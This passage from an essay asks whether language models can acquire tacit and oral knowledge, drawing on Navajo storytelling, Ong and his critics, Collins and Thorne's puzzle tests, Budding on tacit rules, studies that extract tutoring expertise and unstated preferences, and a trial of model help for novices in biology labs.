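Navajo custom also restricts Coyote stories to winter, but anyone can play a tape or read a transcript at any time of year. Toelken later learned that people could also use parts of the stories in healing and in witchcraft, and he gave up that line of research. After Yellowman died, Toelken sent the original tapes to the storyteller's widow, knowing that the family might destroy them. He explained why in "The Yellowman Tapes" (1998).

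A model can learn the rule about winter from Toelken's articles, because he stated it. But if the corpus contains the stories without that rule, nothing in the text would lead the model to treat them differently from other folk tales. It also has no way to check whether the person asking has any right to hear them. Some communities' knowledge is therefore missing from the training text by choice, and collecting more of it would make matters worse.

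Better transcription can preserve some of the performance. In *Finding the Center* (1972), Dennis Tedlock printed stories from the Zuni people of New Mexico with a new line for each pause and capital letters for loud speech. Audio recordings preserve more, and some models can learn from them, but a recording doesn't restrict who may listen.

Walter Ong, a scholar of literature and religion, argued in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that writing changes how people think. In a culture without writing, people keep only the knowledge they can remember. Ong believed that they therefore rely on set phrases, repetition and concrete situations when they speak and think, and that writing makes abstract categories and long chains of analysis possible. If he was right, a corpus of written text lacks oral cultures' way of thinking as well as their stories.

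Part of his evidence came from Luria's interviews with Uzbek villagers, and part from Milman Parry and Albert Lord, who recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. They had one singer, Avdo Međedović, listen to a song of 2,294 lines that he had never heard. He then sang his own version in 6,313 lines, rebuilding the story from a large stock of phrases and scenes rather than memorising a text. A transcript of his performance therefore records one version of a song that has no fixed wording, but not his ability to produce the next version. A model trained on enough such transcripts might still learn some of the patterns he used.

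Ong's critics accept that performance matters but doubt that oral cultures share one way of thinking. The anthropologist Ruth Finnegan pointed out in *Oral Poetry* (1977) that Somali poets often compose their work before performing it, and that reciters then memorise the words. Brian Street argued in *Literacy in Theory and Practice* (1984) that the effects of writing depend on what a society uses it for. Scribner and Cole found in Liberia that literacy without schooling brought only narrow gains, which supports Street's argument.

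The critics have the better evidence about thought in general. If they are right, text can represent how people in oral cultures reason, so recording more speech could fill much of this gap. But the losses in Yellowman's case would remain even if Ong's theory were wrong and Navajo listeners reasoned exactly as readers do.

Craft knowledge is even harder to transcribe, since the craftsman may say very little. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi describe how the Japanese company Matsushita developed a home bread machine in the 1980s. Early versions kneaded the dough badly, and the engineers couldn't work out why. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, trained with a hotel's head baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She called this a "twisting stretch", and after much trial and error the engineers imitated it with ribs inside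 the machine.

Nonaka and Takeuchi regard this as tacit knowledge becoming explicit. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Collins replied in 2007 that the machine reproduces only part of what a baker does, and that the people who use it supply much of the rest. Tanaka's phrase was useful to colleagues who could keep testing dough. A model trained on the phrase would learn that bakers twist dough, but not how hard to twist it or when to stop.

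### Talk that models don't hear

Collins and Thorne apply the same reasoning to language models. They argue that scientific knowledge begins in conversation among small groups of experts, and that only some of it later reaches print. A model trained on publications may reproduce settled science well, but it has little text to learn from at the research frontier.

Their main example is a survey in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent called the paper professionally done. The physicists still recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had few scientific achievements. The journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the paper's hostility to relativity seemed out of date. Collins also attributed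 the physicists' response to scientific training, which directs attention towards some journals and away from others.

Collins and Thorne think that these judgements are almost entirely tacit and that physicists acquire them mainly by talking to one another. But an obscure journal, a closed circle of citations and an author's thin record all leave traces in writing, and Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar judgements from the statistics of the literature. They reply that a purely statistical filter would reject every radical idea, while physicists know that they might be ignoring an "unknown Einstein" and sometimes consider a strange proposal, especially one from a respected colleague. They didn't test whether models and physicists would sort a set of papers differently.

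Collins and Thorne tested 20 model versions on a variant of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show. One of three boxes holds a car, and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to box B, because box A still has its original 1/3 chance of holding the car and box B now has the other 2/3. In their variant, the players are survivors of an apocalypse.

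In April 2025, all the models gave switching as the answer, and none of their answers accounted for the possibility that a survivor might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers the team counted considered that possibility. For someone who wants a goat, keeping box A is better than switching because box A has a 2/3 chance of holding one. One person chose the open box C, which would guarantee a goat if the rules allowed it.

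The human answers were less uniform than they look. The team received 14 and rejected four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the standard solution. The test also probably doesn't concern unwritten knowledge, since many novels and survival guides explain why livestock is useful when there is no petrol. The models more likely failed to use something they had learned, as they did when they could identify a user's country but still chose the wrong units.

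Collins and Thorne themselves offer a similar explanation, which they call overshadowing: a familiar problem dominates the training text so heavily that models miss a change to it. In one case they cite, GPT-4o gave the cat in Schrödinger's thought experiment a 50% chance of survival, even though the question said the cat was dead when it went into the box.

They expect models to solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, once people have discussed it online, and they would attribute this to the new text rather than to better reasoning. That may be correct for this puzzle, but then a later success couldn't count against their view. A fair test would need new puzzles every time, with unpublished answers.

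Collins and Thorne claim more broadly that models fail as soon as a question goes beyond what people have written, which is hard to reconcile with recent mathematics. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Chuma and colleagues cite AlphaProof Nexus, a system that solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Collins and Thorne do allow for machine discoveries in what they call hypernormal science, where everyone agrees on the methods and only puzzles remain. Proving a precisely stated conjecture may fit that description, but deciding which conjectures are worth proving probably doesn't.

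Chuma and colleagues point out that a program can check such a proof but that nobody can state the learned judgements that guided the search for it. A system that practises and learns from its successes can therefore develop know-how that no human wrote down. This doesn't give it the know-how of a particular human community, which is what Collins and Thorne mean.

They also accept that models may soon learn from speech. They worry that such a model would absorb everybody's talk, while scientists carefully limit whose talk counts, and that listening to a single group might not be enough. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still lacked the general physics training that some of their judgements depend on. Both are serious practical obstacles, but a laboratory could record its own meetings and train a model on them alongside physics textbooks. The argument is therefore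 stronger as an account of what current models have had access to than as a limit on what a model could learn.

### Rules that nobody stated

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that models can acquire tacit knowledge. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge as a rule that guides a system's behaviour without the system storing it as a readable statement.

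Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences do. The system must also use the same mechanism for all cases that share a meaning. For example, a model shouldn't have memorised "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to Paris" as two unrelated strings. Finally, inputs with the same meaning must share some property that activates that mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks failed this last condition because they represent a word such as "coffee" slightly differently in each context. Budding relaxes the condition, arguing that similar inputs only need similar representations.

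Her evidence for a common mechanism comes from experiments in which Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, an early language model. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's stored location from Paris to another city, the model gave the new location even when they reworded the prompt, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit would have changed only one. Budding notes that the edits didn't always carry over to other wordings. Hase and colleagues later found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well, so a successful edit may not show where a model stores a fact.

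Budding and Collins disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mean different things by "tacit." Budding calls knowledge tacit because of how the model stores it, while Collins calls it tacit because people haven't put it into words. Budding's example is the location of the Eiffel Tower, which many web pages state, so it doesn't show that unwritten knowledge can reach a model.

Grammar is a better example. Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules they can't state. English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", but few could give the rule. Budding cites fairly robust evidence that language models learn grammatical rules, and the models' fluent writing also suggests that they do. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many sets of rules can describe the same behaviour, so a model that writes correct English may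 not be using the rules people use. But it has still learned to do something that most writers in its corpus couldn't have explained.

Know-how can reach a model from text without anyone describing it, as long as people leave evidence of it in what they write. Writers follow the rules of grammar in every sentence, so a corpus contains an enormous number of examples even of rules that nobody states. The same may be true of many conventions of politeness, argument and storytelling. It isn't true of the laser, because a physicist can describe the experiment without giving any clue to the length of the lead.

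### Learning from what experts do

Tutoring by text message leaves such evidence. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used 700 conversations between mathematics tutors and children in first to fifth grade, each ending with a mistake by the child. In one, the tutor asks for 6 times 9 plus 2, and the child answers 99. For each mistake, the collection includes a novice tutor's reply and an expert's alternative.

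The team gave GPT-4o examples of both kinds of reply and asked it to write down the steps that experts seemed to follow. For comparison, they used a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors. In a preregistered experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics responded to children's mistakes. Each person received either the steps drawn from the conversations, the interview-based method, steps that GPT-4o had written without seeing any conversations, or no guidance.

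The steps drawn from conversations brought novices closer to the experts' scores than the experts' own explanation did. They also improved GPT-4o's own replies. Cho and colleagues found that the steps mainly captured how experts communicate. Experts may communicate this way without noticing, and so not mention it in interviews.

GPT-4o also rated the replies for usefulness, warmth and how human they sounded, so it may have favoured replies that followed its own advice. The team compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of experienced tutors on 40 conversations. The tutors agreed well with one another about overall quality but only moderately about which replies sounded human. The ratings don't measure whether any child learned more.

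People also reveal unstated standards when they choose between pieces of work. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled 2.8 million texts with 317 million judgements that people had made in the ordinary course of events, such as accepting a paper, awarding a prize or voting for a joke. They divided each preference into four parts:

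P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

P(X) is the preference for text X. V(X) is the part a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. A(X) is the part written criteria can describe, such as whether a research paper makes suitable comparisons. T(X) is a shared preference that neither captures, perhaps for elegant presentation, and ε(X) is noise and personal taste.

To estimate T(X), the team trained one model on the texts and judgements and another only on scores from programs and written criteria. The articulability gap is how much better the first model performs. Other language models had proposed the criteria, so the gap might exist only because they missed some good ones. The team therefore estimated the value of undiscovered criteria with a method from ecology. Ecologists use it to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, based on how often new ones still turn up.

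Programs and written criteria did not fully account for the preference in any of the seven fields. They accounted for at least 85% of it in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The unexplained share varied more widely between individual tasks, ranging from 8% to 28% in software engineering. The paper places humour in the less articulable group but elsewhere describes it as highly articulable.

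The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement (ρ = .46), which fits Collins's idea that some knowledge belongs to a community. Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, but the gap could still include patterns that have little to do with expertise.

Even so, a fairly small language model learned something about a community's taste that written criteria had failed to convey. This required a great many of the community's verdicts, but not its conversations. Spangher and colleagues also found that the more they emphasised written criteria, the more of the unstated preference their models lost, whereas emphasising the unstated preference didn't make the models lose the written criteria. Developers who post-train models with written rules may therefore remove some of what the models could learn from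 examples.

### Novices in the laboratory

A model that has picked up an expert's know-how may still be unable to pass it on to someone who has to work with their hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with help from language models or with only the internet. Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological procedures and troubleshooting, but those tests require no manual skill.

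Of the novices who had a model's help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. These percentages match 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, a difference of one person. So few people finished that the trial, which used models from mid-2025, could have missed a meaningful effect in either direction. It also compared two sources of mostly written advice, so it doesn't show how many more novices would have finished with an experienced colleague beside them.
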